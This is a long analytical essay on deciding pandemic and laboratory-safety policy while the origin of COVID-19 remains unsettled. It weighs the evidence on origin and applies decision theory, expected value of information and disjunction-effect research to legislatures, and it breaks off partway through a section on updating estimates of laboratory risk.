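# Acting on catastrophic-risk policy when the motivating question may never be resolved

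## The COVID-19 origin dispute and why it may never be settled

The coronavirus SARS-CoV-2 causes COVID-19, a disease first noticed in Wuhan, China, in December 2019. Countries have reported more than 7 million deaths to the World Health Organization (WHO), which estimates the true toll at 20 million or more. Nobody has established how the virus first reached people. Most virologists who study how pandemics start think it came from an animal. Others, including the Trump administration, hold that it came from a laboratory in Wuhan.

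The dispute matters for policy because an origin in the wildlife trade seems to call for controls on that trade, while a laboratory origin seems to call for stricter laboratory rules. Governments have to decide on both before the question is settled, and it may never be. They face the same problem with other catastrophic risks. For example, people disagree about how dangerous advanced AI systems will be, and lawmakers cannot count on a settled answer before they have to act.

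### The two hypotheses

One hypothesis is spillover, the passage of a virus from an animal to a person outside research. The virus might have come straight from a bat, or through some other animal that caught it from bats and then ended up on sale. The rival hypothesis is a laboratory or research origin, and it covers three rather different stories:

- A researcher caught the virus from an animal while collecting samples in the field.
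- Scientists brought a natural virus into a laboratory, and it escaped through an accident or a lapse in safety.
- Scientists altered a virus, and the altered version escaped.

These three explanations are worth distinguishing because evidence that the genome looks natural counts against an altered virus but not against the other two. Similarly, a ban on altering viruses would not prevent a field collector from becoming infected.

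The best evidence for spillover is geographical. Many of the earliest known patients had worked at, visited or lived near the Huanan Seafood Market, which sold live wild animals. The cases still cluster around the market when researchers exclude every patient with a known link to it, according to *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), a report by an expert group that WHO set up. Supporters also point to a 2024 study in the journal *Cell*, which found genetic traces of the virus and of animals susceptible to it in the same small part of the market. The related viruses that cause SARS and MERS also jumped to people from animals.

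None of this evidence directly shows the virus passing from an animal to a person. No animal from the market has tested positive. Of the 174 known cases from 2019, about 45 percent of those with usable information had no history of visiting any market. The early Chinese case definition may also have skewed the map of cases toward the Huanan market, since a link to it could help a patient qualify as a suspected case. The WHO group accepted that the market mattered in the early spread, but could not tell whether the virus first infected people there or arrived with someone already infected.

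Supporters of a laboratory origin point out that the outbreak began in the city that houses the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a leading centre for research on SARS-like coronaviruses. They also cite the furin cleavage site, a short stretch of the virus's spike protein that human enzymes can cut, which helps the virus enter cells. None of the virus's known close relatives has this site. Their other main argument is that nobody has found an infected intermediate host after years of searching.

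The coincidence of place is evidence, but how much it should count depends on how often spillover would be expected in a city like Wuhan anyway. The furin argument is weaker than it sounds, because similar sites are common in more distant coronaviruses, including the one that causes MERS, and the WHO group found no evidence favouring deliberate manipulation over natural mutation and recombination (the swapping of genetic material between viruses). No source animal has been found, but nobody has shown that any laboratory held a virus closer to SARS-CoV-2 than its closest known relatives. Those relatives, one of which the Wuhan institute held as a bat sample, match SARS-CoV-2 across roughly 96 to 97 percent of the genome, which is too distant for either to be its direct source.

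### Where official bodies stand

The WHO group published its assessment in June 2025, after 52 meetings over more than three years. It concluded that the available science best supports spillover, but called the origin itself "inconclusive". The group had genetic evidence to weigh on whether the virus had been altered in a laboratory. It had almost no evidence on a possible accident with a natural virus, in the field or in the laboratory, because China had not supplied the records, so it neither confirmed nor ruled out that hypothesis. The group was not fully united. Three of its 27 members (from China, Russia and Cambodia) asked to have their names left off, and a fourth did the same and resigned. One of the remaining authors objected to evaluating a laboratory incident at all.

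US intelligence agencies disagree about the origin of COVID-19. The National Intelligence Council, a body of senior analysts, set out their positions in a memo dated 17 January 2025 that became public only in June 2026. According to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*, the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Energy favoured a laboratory-related origin, while four other agencies and the council itself favoured a natural one. The council stressed that both remained plausible. The CIA had only just come to favour a laboratory-related origin, and news reports at the time said the change was not based on new intelligence.

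The number of agencies on each side is not very informative without their confidence levels. The CIA holds its view with "low" confidence, and AllSides' *New CIA assessment claims COVID-19 virus 'probably' came from Chinese laboratory* (2025) explains that this label suggests deficient, inconclusive or contradictory evidence. Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026), an overview by the US broadcaster NPR, describes the agencies on the laboratory side as having low to moderate confidence. Three agencies leaning toward a laboratory origin on evidence they rate so poorly should not change an outsider's view much, and neither should the agencies leaning the other way.

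The White House expresses no such doubt on its web page *Lab Leak* (2025), subtitled "The True Origins of Covid-19". It argues, among other things, that the virus has a feature "not found in nature", that researchers at the Wuhan institute fell ill with COVID-like symptoms in autumn 2019, and that proof of a natural origin would have surfaced by now. If the feature is the furin cleavage site, the first argument conflicts with the WHO group's finding about other coronaviruses. Staff health records could test the claim about sick researchers, but they are among the records China has withheld.

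On 18 June 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, released nearly 400 pages of files on the origin. The most discussed is an assessment from May 2020 by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government research centre in California. Its analysts listed four conditions for the accidental release of a modified virus:

- access to a close relative of SARS-CoV-2
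- a system for modifying coronaviruses
- experiments involving the human receptor that the virus uses to enter cells
- safety failures or accidents in coronavirus work

They judged that all the necessary conditions were present at the Wuhan institute in mid-to-late 2019.

They then placed "equal weight" on three possible origins, which U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe* lists as natural emergence, the escape of a natural virus, and the escape of a modified one. Taken literally, this puts two-thirds of the total weight on a laboratory origin, though the phrase is easy to misread as an even split between nature and a laboratory. I would be wary of relying on either fraction.

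The analysts had shown only that an accident was possible, and they were writing two years before the main studies of the market appeared.

ODNI went much further in the statement it released with the files, *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*. The title treats a laboratory leak as fact, and the statement accuses Anthony Fauci, who led the US infectious-disease institute until 2022, of manipulating intelligence assessments and lying to Congress. U.S. Right to Know, a campaigning newsroom that has sued for origin records and has no obvious motive to play them down, judged that the documents gave "a more limited picture". The documents include emails in which analysts argued over both hypotheses. Before the Senate questioned Fauci that July, Fortune (2026) reported that there was no new scientific information in favour of a leak.

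### What stands in the way of an answer

Some of the evidence was perishable. The animals on sale in Wuhan in late 2019 are long dead, and the WHO group still has no thorough investigation of the farms and traders that supplied them. Doctors at first looked for pneumonia, so they probably missed people with mild illness or none, and the first people infected may be among them. Chinese scientists later checked more than 43,000 stored blood samples from Wuhan donors and found no antibodies to the virus, which is evidence against wide early spread but cannot identify a first case.

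Governments probably hold other evidence that they will not release. According to the WHO group, China has not released 508 viral sequences from patients in January and February 2020. It has also refused requests for laboratory audits and further interviews with staff, and has proposed that investigators look at laboratories in other countries instead. Data from swabs taken at the market in January 2020 became public only in 2023.

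The United States withholds material too. In a letter of 16 June 2026, ODNI (2026) named seven other agencies and departments that had withheld parts of the intelligence memos, mostly citing classification. WHO has asked governments for the data behind their intelligence reports, without success. In November 2026, *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* (Kamb, 2026) reported that a retired CIA officer disputed ODNI's position that it could release no more, claiming that the intelligence reports stayed readable after redaction.

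Political stakes also make the dispute hard to settle. A laboratory accident would expose China's government to blame for the pandemic and embarrass the US agencies that paid for coronavirus research in Wuhan. The Trump administration has publicly committed itself to the lab-leak explanation and would find it awkward to retreat. Virologists have something to lose as well. Felicia Goodrum, a virologist at Dartmouth College, told NPR that the continuing fight and cuts in funding were already hindering work to prevent the next pandemic. Almost everyone with the standing to announce an answer therefore has a reason to prefer one, and many people would distrust the announcement, though none of this makes any particular claim false.

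### Three senses of "never resolved"

When people say that the origin question may never be resolved, they can mean any of three things.

People who say the dispute over COVID-19's origin may never be settled might mean that the evidence no longer exists. If the only proof of spillover was an infected animal that a trader sold in November 2019, no amount of cooperation can recover it.

People who say the dispute may never be settled may mean that the evidence exists but people will not agree on what it shows. The map of early cases is public, and some readers think it shows where the outbreak began, while others think it shows where doctors looked hardest for cases. Something similar happened on a smaller scale within the CIA, which changed its assessment without new intelligence.

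Or they may mean that the answer will come too late. Historians might settle the matter using an archive that opens in 2060, long after governments have written their rules for laboratories and markets. Whether an answer is too late depends on the decision, so one that comes too late for this year's lawmakers may still come in time for their successors.

Withheld records do not belong permanently under any of these headings. While they stay secret, they affect a decision much as destroyed records would. A release could settle the question, start a new dispute or come after the decision, and nobody without access to them can tell in advance which. So "may never be settled" is a forecast that a change of policy in Beijing could overturn.

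### Probability and expected value

Someone who has to act without knowing the answer can still judge how likely each answer is. A *prior probability* is how likely they think a claim is before seeing a piece of evidence, and a *posterior probability* is how likely they think it is afterwards. How much the probability changes depends on how much better the evidence fits one hypothesis than the other.

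People can reason correctly from the same evidence and still disagree about the origin of COVID-19. As an example with invented numbers, the cluster of cases around the market might be ten times as likely after spillover as after a laboratory accident. Someone who initially put the probability of a laboratory origin at 50 percent should then lower it to about 9 percent, while someone who started at 90 percent should lower it only to about 47 percent. A third person, who suspects that the early search for patients was biased towards the market, might think the cluster only twice as likely after spillover and would move from 50 percent to about 33 percent.

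The same distinction applies to a figure often cited in the debate. Michael Worobey, an evolutionary biologist who worked on the market studies, told NPR in 2022 that the chance of a coincidence was "1 in 10,000". Michigan Public describes the coincidence as a virus coming from a laboratory but having its first cluster at the market. If the number means the chance of seeing that cluster after a laboratory accident, it measures the strength of a clue, not the probability that the virus came from a laboratory. That probability also depends on the prior and on whether the case data are sound.

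*Expected value* accounts for the stakes by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance over the next decade that a laboratory accident starts a pandemic costing $10 trillion, a little below the range of $11–16 trillion that the WHO group cites for COVID-19. A safeguard that halves the chance has an expected benefit of half a percent of $10 trillion, or $50 billion. If the chance is really 0.1 percent, the benefit falls to $5 billion. A $1 billion safeguard is worth buying on either estimate, but a $20 billion one is worth buying only on the higher estimate, so deciding whether to buy it requires addressing the disagreement about probabilities.

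As early as 2021, a commentary in Think Global Health argued that there was "no need to wait for a definitive answer" before investing in laboratory safety. The biosafety claim to be tested is that governments should strengthen laboratory safety and oversight of dangerous pathogen research now, because those measures are worth their cost whether the virus came from an animal or from research. The corresponding claim for AI is that governments should adopt certain safeguards on advanced systems now, because they are worth their cost even if the systems turn out to be less dangerous than the most worried researchers expect.

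## When the answer to a question cannot change the decision

If the same choice is best under every possible answer to a question, nobody needs the answer before choosing. The American statistician Leonard Savage called this the sure-thing principle in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). The claim that laboratory safeguards are worth their cost wherever the virus came from relies on this principle.

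### The sure-thing principle and dominance

In Savage's example, a businessman is thinking of buying some property and believes that the outcome of the next presidential election affects how attractive it is. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Republican would. He should therefore buy now, without waiting for the election. *The Sure-Thing Principle* (Pearl, 2016) gives the general rule that someone who would prefer one act to another if they knew an event had happened, and also if they knew it had not, should prefer that act while knowing nothing about the event.

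The sure-thing principle is closely related to *dominance*. One act dominates another if it does at least as well whatever the facts turn out to be, and better in at least one case that has some chance of being true. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in a paper also called *The Sure-Thing Principle*, show that Savage's informal idea covers two versions of this reasoning. One compares the final results of two acts, with no uncertainty left, and the other compares the acts when people have learned something but not everything.

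The version with partial knowledge applies to the COVID-19 debate. A government that learned the origin of the virus still wouldn't know whether its upgraded laboratories will stop an accident in 2035. The answer would only change how much benefit it should expect from the upgrades. So "worth it either way" means that the expected benefit exceeds the cost under both answers. A country could still pay for upgrades and never have the accident they guard against.

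Savage thought hardly any other principle of decision was as widely accepted as this one, but conceded that it settles a decision "all too seldom". Many acts look good under one answer and bad under another, and in those cases it helps to know how much learning the answer is worth.

### What an answer is worth

The *expected value of perfect information* (EVPI) is how much better someone can expect to do by learning the true answer before choosing. Write p(s) for the probability of each possible answer s, and v(a, s) for the net value of act a if s is true. Then:

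EVPI = Σₛ p(s) maxₐ v(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ p(s) v(a, s)

The first part is the average result for a government that learns the answer and then picks the best act. The part after the minus sign is the result for a government that has to pick one act in advance. The difference is never negative, because a government can always ignore what it learns.

Here is an example with invented numbers, in billions of dollars. The benefits are larger if the origin was a laboratory, because that answer would raise the estimated risk of another laboratory accident.

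| Measure | Cost | Losses prevented if "laboratory" | Losses prevented if "natural" | Net value if "laboratory" | Net value if "natural" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory upgrades | 2 | 9 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Broad ban on risky experiments | 7 | 12 | 6 | 5 | −1 |

The upgrades' benefits exceed their cost under both answers. At even odds, their expected value is 5. A government that learned the origin first would still buy them and could also expect 5, so learning the answer adds no value to this decision. This is true at any odds, so someone who puts the chance of a laboratory origin at 5 percent can vote for the same upgrades as someone who puts it at 95 percent.

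The answer can change the decision about the ban. Compared only with doing nothing, and at even odds, the ban has an expected value of 2 (half of 5, minus half of 1), so a government that has to decide today should adopt it. A government that knew the answer would adopt the ban only if the virus came from a laboratory, gaining 5 in that case and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2.5. The answer is therefore worth 0.5, and the government should pay up to $500 million for it.

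That figure depends on the starting probability. If p is the chance of a laboratory origin, the ban is worth 6p − 1, which is positive whenever p is above one in six. The answer is worth the most, about 0.83, when p is one in six, because the government is then indifferent between adopting the ban and dropping it. At 90 percent, the answer is worth only 0.1. So an answer is most valuable to the person closest to changing their mind about the policy, who may not be the person most unsure about the origin.

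The value of perfect information is also an upper limit that real investigations will not reach. Suppose investigators would give the right verdict 80 percent of the time, whichever answer is true. Starting from even odds, a verdict of "natural" would leave a 20 percent chance of a laboratory origin. The ban would still be worth 0.2, so the government would adopt it whatever the investigators concluded, and their work would be worth nothing to this decision. If they were right 90 percent of the time, their work would be worth 0.2. The CIA's low-confidence assessment may be too unreliable to change even some decisions that do depend on the truth.

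### Where the argument breaks down

The sure-thing principle can fail if the act changes the probability of the event. Pearl credits the philosopher Richard Jeffrey with an example that alters Savage's story. The election is now for mayor, and the businessman thinks his purchase would help the Democrat, whom he expects to be a disaster for the city. Buying would be a good deal after the election, whoever won, but buying beforehand could help bring about the disaster.

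Pearl fixes the principle by applying it only where the choice of act does not affect the event's probability. In symbols, P(B | do(f)) = P(B | do(g)), where do(f) means that someone carries out act f. The principle still holds if acts and events are merely correlated. For example, the countries that suspect a laboratory accident may also be the ones that tighten their laboratory rules, but this would not make the rules a cause of the accident.

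The origin of COVID-19 passes this test, since no law can alter what happened in 2019, but the cause of the *next* pandemic does not, because policy can affect it. Suppose a laboratory accident would cost 100, and upgrades costing 2 would cut the chance of one from 10 percent to 3 percent. The upgrades lower the expected loss from 10 to 5, including their price. Comparing the cases separately makes not buying look better, because a government with the upgrades loses 102 instead of 100 if an accident happens and 2 instead of nothing if it doesn't. That comparison is mistaken because it treats the accident as fixed, when the point of the upgrades is to prevent it.

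The same error is easy to make about AI. A sure-thing argument must rest on a fact that the decision doesn't affect, and whether advanced systems cause a catastrophe depends partly on the safeguards. The argument can instead rest on how dangerous the systems would be without the safeguards.

A related mistake can make a useless measure look good. Pearl gives the example of doctors who get better at detecting an illness and so move some people from the "healthy" group to the "sick" group. Average survival rises in both groups, though nobody lives longer. Similarly, a regulator might move the riskiest experiments in ordinary laboratories to high-security ones. If these experiments were less risky than the usual high-security work, the average risk per experiment would fall in both kinds of laboratory, even if every experiment stayed as dangerous as before.

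A more practical problem is that a measure can beat doing nothing under both answers without being the best choice under both. Suppose the legislature could also control the wildlife trade, at a cost of 3, which would prevent losses of 1 if the answer is "laboratory" and 12 if it is "natural". The net value of these controls is −2 or 9. If the legislature has money or time for only one measure, it should choose the upgrades at even odds, since their expected value is 5 and that of the wildlife controls is 3.5. If it knew the answer, it would choose the upgrades for "laboratory" and the wildlife controls for "natural", with an average net value of 8. The answer is now worth 3, the difference between 8 and 5, even though the value of the upgrades has not changed.

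This problem disappears if the legislature can adopt both the upgrades and the wildlife controls and their benefits add up. The upgrades then belong in the best plan under either answer, and the origin matters only for the wildlife controls. So the argument that the origin matters for laboratory safety is reasonable if the measures compete for the same budget, staff or political attention, and much weaker if they do not. The choice of comparison can also make a measure look worse. The ban looked worthwhile compared with doing nothing, but it is worse than the upgrades under either answer.

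A package can also hide a part whose merit depends on the origin. Suppose a bill contains both the upgrades and the ban, and again the benefits add up. The bill is worth 12 under a laboratory origin and 2 under a natural one. Its sponsor can truthfully say that it is worth passing either way, even though the ban loses 1 under a natural origin, because the upgrades make up for the loss. Legislators who have to accept or reject the whole bill gain nothing from knowing the origin. If they can vote on the two parts separately, the answer is worth 0.5, as it was for the ban alone. Someone who claims that a reform package makes sense whatever the origin should therefore be able to show that each part does, or explain why the parts cannot be separated.

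### Whether people follow the principle

Even where the logic is sound, people may not act on it. The classic evidence is Tversky and Shafir's *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* (1992). They call it a *disjunction effect* when people would choose an option if they knew an event had happened, and also if they knew it had not, but do not choose it while the event is uncertain.

In one experiment, students imagined that they had just taken a hard exam and could buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii or pay a small fee to hold the offer and decide later. Among students who knew whether they had passed or failed, an average of 55.5 percent chose to buy the holiday, according to figures in *Quantum Operation of Affective Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Most of those who did not yet know their result chose not to buy it.

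Tversky and Shafir's explanation is that people want a reason for what they do. A student who passed can treat the holiday as a celebration, and one who failed as a chance to recover. A student who does not know the result has neither reason clearly available, and tends not to think through both cases. Something similar could happen with laboratory safety. If the virus came from a laboratory, the reason to upgrade laboratories is to fix what went wrong. If it came from nature, the reason is that scientists will have to handle more wild viruses to prepare for the next spillover. A lawmaker who does not know the origin may find neither reason compelling.

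The other well-known problem involves a gamble with an equal chance of winning $200 or losing $100. Students imagined having played it once and said whether they would play again. *Brainwave Phase Stability*, a later modelling paper, tabulates two experiments by Tversky and Shafir. In both, 69 percent accepted the second gamble after a win. After a loss, 57 percent accepted in one experiment and 59 percent in the other. When students did not know the outcome of the first gamble, only 38 and 35 percent accepted. One of the experiments gave all three versions to the same students, who numbered 98 according to *New Empirical Evidence on Disjunction Effect and Cultural Dependence* (2017).

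These percentages do not by themselves show that anyone broke the principle. If 69 percent accept after a win and 59 percent after a loss, as few as 28 percent would accept in both cases, and all of them could be among the 35 percent who accepted without knowing the outcome.

A later experiment by Shafir and Tversky gives stronger evidence. It used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does. Each participant played the same games under three conditions. Nasu and Maruyama (2026), in *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability*, report that players defected on 97 percent of trials when they knew their opponent had defected, 84 percent when they knew their opponent had cooperated, and only 63 percent when they did not know. The first two figures imply that players would defect against either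 known move in at least 81 percent of cases, so in at least 18 percent of cases a player who would defect either way cooperated when unsure.

Researchers have argued for years about whether such results conflict with probability theory, since 63 does not lie between 84 and 97. Some have borrowed the mathematics of quantum mechanics to explain them. Nasu and Maruyama prove that ordinary probability can reproduce any such set of rates if players hold degrees of expectation about their opponent rather than feeling certain. This seems right, but a player who would defect in both known cases and cooperates in the unknown one still violates Savage's principle.

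The 1992 experiments have a mixed replication record. FORRT's *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt, by Ziano and colleagues in 2021. They recruited 890 people online and measured the effect with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. The effect replicated in the problem about paying to know, with a V of 0.30 compared with 0.22 in the original. It did not replicate in the gamble, where V fell from 0.26 to 0.11 and the 95 percent confidence interval included zero. The paying-to-know result is more relevant to policy because it concerns people who give something up to postpone a decision.

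### What happens when people wait for an answer

Bastardi and Shafir (1998), in *On the Pursuit and Misuse of Useless Information*, found that waiting for a useless answer can change a decision as well as delay it. They call information *instrumental* if it could alter what a person does. If you will go fishing whether or not it rains, the forecast is not instrumental, though it may affect how much you enjoy the day.

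In "On the Pursuit and Misuse of Useless Information" (1998), Anthony Bastardi and Eldar Shafir gave Princeton and Stanford undergraduates a series of imaginary decisions. One was whether to register for an interesting course. Of 140 students told that a less popular professor would teach it, 82 percent registered. In a separate group told that the professor was excellent, everyone registered. So for most students, the professor's identity should not have mattered. Another 149 students read that they would find out the next day who was teaching, and 56 percent of them chose to wait. When those who had waited were told it would be the less popular professor, nearly half decided not to register.

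Two other problems worked the same way. Students acted as admissions officers unsure whether an applicant's average grade was an A or a B, or as loan officers unsure whether an applicant had an unpaid debt of $5,000 or $25,000. Those who waited learned that the grade was a B and the debt was $5,000.

| Decision | Students (fact known / fact pending) | Chose to wait | Said yes, fact known from the start | Said yes in total, fact pending at first |
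|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register for the course | 140 / 149 | 56% | 82% | 71% |
| Admit the applicant | 261 / 278 | 74% | 57% | 46% |
| Approve the mortgage | 122 / 111 | 75% | 29% | 56% |

The students were not wrong to wait, since waiting had no downside for them. The last two columns are more worrying, because they show that both groups ended up with the same facts but made different choices. In the mortgage problem, the approval rate nearly doubled. Contrast may explain part of this, because a $5,000 debt looks small to someone who has just been worrying about $25,000. Bastardi and Shafir include this contrast in their explanation, but it means the experiment does not isolate the effect of waiting.

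If the finding carries over to governments, waiting to learn the origin of COVID-19 does harm beyond the delay. Legislators who had announced that they were waiting would find it awkward to treat the eventual answer as unimportant. Firm evidence of a natural origin might then lead them to reject laboratory reforms that they would have passed if they had known in January 2020 that the virus was natural.

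### How to get people to think through both answers

The disjunction effect is easy to weaken, which is fairly encouraging. Tversky and Shafir reported that people satisfied the sure-thing principle once they knew what they would prefer under each outcome. The economists Esponda and Vespa (2023) tested a similar idea in *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, with 1,164 subjects and five problems in which a choice matters only in some situations.

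One study tested the sure-thing principle with five choice problems. In one of them, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are yellow or blue in an unknown mix, and the subject can bet on "red or blue" or on "yellow or blue". Both bets win if the ball is blue, so the choice matters only if it is red or yellow. The usual version of the problem leaves the subject to notice this. The other version asks which bet the subject would choose if the ball is not blue. Someone who answers the two versions differently has violated the sure-thing principle, and between 20 and 70 percent of subjects did so, depending on the problem. In four of the five problems, the second version roughly halved the number of choices that conflicted with Savage's axioms. In the fifth, about as many subjects moved away from the axioms as toward them.

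Esponda and Vespa also tried pointing out when the choice would matter, without asking subjects to imagine being in that situation. This produced no statistically significant improvement in tests with the urn and a committee vote. The result suggests that repeatedly telling legislators that the virus's origin does not matter may not persuade them. It would probably work better to ask them to suppose that the virus came from a market, decide how they would vote on laboratory upgrades, and then do the same for a laboratory origin.

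*Probabilistic States versus Multiple Certainties*, by Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa, suggests that uncertainty itself makes a dominant strategy harder to choose. In one version of the experiment, subjects offered a price for a firm whose value might be low or high. In another, they offered a single price to two firms, one of each value. The calculations were comparable, but subjects were much more likely to choose a dominant strategy when both firms definitely existed.

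Explaining the principle does not persuade everyone, however. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that many people who had broken it kept their choices after reading an argument for it. When economists repeated the test with 147 paid subjects, 32 of the 60 who had broken the principle switched after reading an argument for it. But 33 of the 87 who had followed it switched away after reading an argument against it, so the overall rate of violations stayed at around 41 percent. These subjects were choosing between lotteries designed to make the principle look doubtful, so the result may overstate how much people resist it in simpler cases like the laboratory upgrades.

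### From students to legislatures

Most of this evidence comes from students or online volunteers who spent a few minutes alone on a decision, often an imaginary one. Legislators have staff, hearings and months to think. Simple oversights should be rarer among them, because somebody will usually point out that a measure makes sense under both answers.

Legislators have to justify their choices in public, and Bastardi and Shafir expected people to be especially keen to defer a decision that affects others and might need defending. About three-quarters of their students did wait in the admissions and mortgage problems, compared with 56 percent in the course problem. The problems differed in other ways too, so this is only suggestive. A little evidence also suggests that expertise does not remove the effect of waiting. In a study of dialysis nurses that Princeton University describes, 65 percent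 were willing to donate a kidney to a relative when they had first chosen to have their compatibility tested, compared with 44 percent when they knew from the start that they were suitable. The question was hypothetical, and none of these experiments involved a legislature.

A majority in a legislature can also break the sure-thing principle when none of its members does, which no experiment on individuals can capture. Suppose three legislators are voting on laboratory upgrades. Allen supports them whatever the virus's origin. Baker values them at 1 if the virus came from a laboratory and at −3 if it did not, because they would then be a waste. Cole thinks a laboratory accident would be a reason to close the research down and upgrades would entrench it, so Cole values them at −3 if the virus came from a laboratory and 1 if it was natural.

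Allen and Baker would pass the upgrades if the three learned that the virus came from a laboratory, and Allen and Cole would pass them if they learned that it was natural. But if they consider the two origins equally likely, Baker and Cole each expect a loss of 1, and the upgrades fail by two votes to one. All three have reasoned correctly, so walking them through the two answers one at a time would not change the result. Changing it would take evidence about the origin, or a bill that Baker or Cole could support without that evidence.

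## How far one pandemic should change the estimate of laboratory risk

The examples in the previous section assumed that a laboratory origin would raise the estimated risk of another laboratory accident. If it should raise that estimate only slightly, few decisions depend on whether the pandemic began in a laboratory. In *Against Learning From Dramatic Events*, a 2024 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argued that the change should be slight. The economist Alex Tabarrok argued in 2025 that a leak would mean the risk of another pandemic is higher than people thought. Much of the disagreement depends on what a reasonable person believed about laboratories before 2020.

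### Alexander's calculation

Alexander imagines someone who was considering two theories before COVID-19. Under one, the chance of a pandemic caused by a laboratory leak is 33 percent per decade, and under the other it is 10 percent. The person thinks the theories are equally likely, so their forecast for any decade is the average, about 21 percent.

Suppose they learn that COVID-19 was a leak. That event was 3.3 times as likely under the first theory as under the second, so the first theory's probability rises from 50 percent to about 76 percent. The forecast for the next decade is the new weighted average, 0.76 × 33% + 0.24 × 10%, or about 27.5 percent.

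Suppose they learn that the virus had a natural origin. A decade without a leak had a 67 percent chance under the first theory and a 90 percent chance under the second. The probability of the first theory falls to about 42 percent, and the forecast falls to about 20 percent. The change is small because a decade without a leak was likely under both theories.

The answer changes policy only if the threshold for acting lies between 20 and 27.5 percent. A government that would ban dangerous virology at an estimated risk of 15 percent should ban it whatever the answer, and one that would act only at 40 percent should not ban it in either case. Alexander thinks anyone alarmed enough to want a ban at 27.5 percent should probably still want one at 20 percent.

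A measure that costs C and cuts the chance of a pandemic by a fraction r is worth adopting when that chance is above a threshold of C/(r × L), where L is the cost of a pandemic. On Alexander's figures, the earlier example of a safeguard that halves the chance of a $10 trillion pandemic is worth up to $1 trillion over the decade if the virus was natural and almost $1.4 trillion if it leaked. The virus's origin therefore affects the decision only if the safeguard's cost, including any useful research it prevents, falls between those two amounts.

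Someone who thinks a leak and a natural origin equally likely, and never learns which it was, should average the two results, which gives about 24 percent. A firm answer would raise or lower that estimate by about four percentage points.

### How much depends on the starting point

Alexander's choice of theories guarantees a fairly small change, because his imaginary person can never forecast less than 10 percent or more than 33 percent, however many leaks happen. One reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that people should instead spread their belief over all the possible rates, and that a single event can change their estimate a lot when that spread is wide.

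The usual way to do this is a *gamma-Poisson model*. It treats leaks as random events that happen at some unknown average rate (the Poisson part) and describes a person's beliefs about that rate with a gamma distribution. Two numbers fix the distribution, and they work like a record of a events in b decades. After one more decade with k events, the expected rate is:

(a + k) / (b + 1)

The record can be imaginary, so "0.2 events in 10 decades" can express the belief that leaks are very rare, even though nobody can observe 0.2 of a pandemic. The table shows the expected number of laboratory-caused pandemics per decade for three starting points.

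| Prior belief | Before COVID-19 | If it leaked | If it was natural | If the origin stays at 50–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 events in 10 decades | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| 0.2 events in 10 decades | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 events in 1 decade | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

The first row is close to Alexander's result. In the second row, the rate is six times as high after a leak as after a natural origin. In the third row, the person starts with the same average as in the first but holds that belief with much less confidence, and the rate is again six times as high after a leak. So how much the answer should change someone's estimate depends on how much evidence they had for a prior of "about 20 percent", as well as on the prior itself.

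In both of the first two rows, the gap between the two answers is about 0.09 pandemics per decade, but it affects different policies. For the measure that halves the risk of a $10 trillion pandemic, the first person needs the answer only if the measure costs between about $0.9 trillion and $1.4 trillion. The second person needs it only if the cost is between about $90 billion and $550 billion. Few laboratory safety proposals would cost a trillion dollars, so the second person is more likely to face a decision that depends on the origin. Both can approve the $1 billion safeguard from the earlier example without knowing the answer.

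Alexander made his numbers up, and published estimates from before the pandemic were lower. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) puts the worldwide chance of a pandemic from research on potentially pandemic pathogens, including deliberate misuse, at 0.016 to 0.8 percent a year, or at most about 8 percent a decade. Cohen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, cite a later estimate that puts the risk from 14 laboratories working on modified bird flu at about 2.5 percent over five years. They think the full risk is probably higher, because that figure covers only one class of pathogen.

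Replacing Alexander's 10 and 33 percent with the two ends of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's range gives a starting forecast of about 4 percent a decade. Confirming a leak would raise the forecast to nearly 8 percent, while confirming a natural origin would leave it just under 4. This near doubling is a bigger change than Alexander found, but it still leaves many policies unaffected.

Someone with a very low prior should also discount moderate evidence that a leak happened. Alexander compares this to discounting a single UFO report. He calls it mathematically correct but "obviously dangerous", because it can become an excuse to ignore every piece of evidence as it arrives.

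### Whether a laboratory origin raises the total risk

In *What Follows from Lab Leak?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), Tabarrok addresses the risk of a pandemic from any source. He argues that the Wuhan research was not especially unusual or advanced, and estimates that 500 to 1,000 laboratories could make a virus capable of killing 20 million people. The number is growing and the work is getting cheaper. He concludes that if such research caused COVID-19, the risks are "larger than we thought and increasing".

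Blaming a laboratory for a pandemic raises the estimate of laboratory risk and leaves one fewer natural pandemic in the record, but Tabarrok argues that the two changes don't cancel out. People already knew about natural pandemics, so one more or less hardly changes the estimate of natural risk. Laboratory risk is newer and less familiar, so a single case should change it more, and the estimate of total risk goes up.

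The gamma-Poisson model supports this argument under one condition. The Center for Global Development describes a model by the company Metabiota that estimates a 2.5 to 3.3 percent annual chance of another pandemic on the scale of COVID-19, or very roughly 0.3 per decade. Suppose that before COVID-19 someone estimated the natural rate at 0.3 pandemics per decade, as confidently as a record of 9 in 30 decades would justify, and the laboratory rate at 0.02, as confidently as 0.2 in 10 decades would justify. They should now expect a total of 0.34 pandemics per decade if COVID-19 was natural and 0.40 if it leaked from a laboratory.

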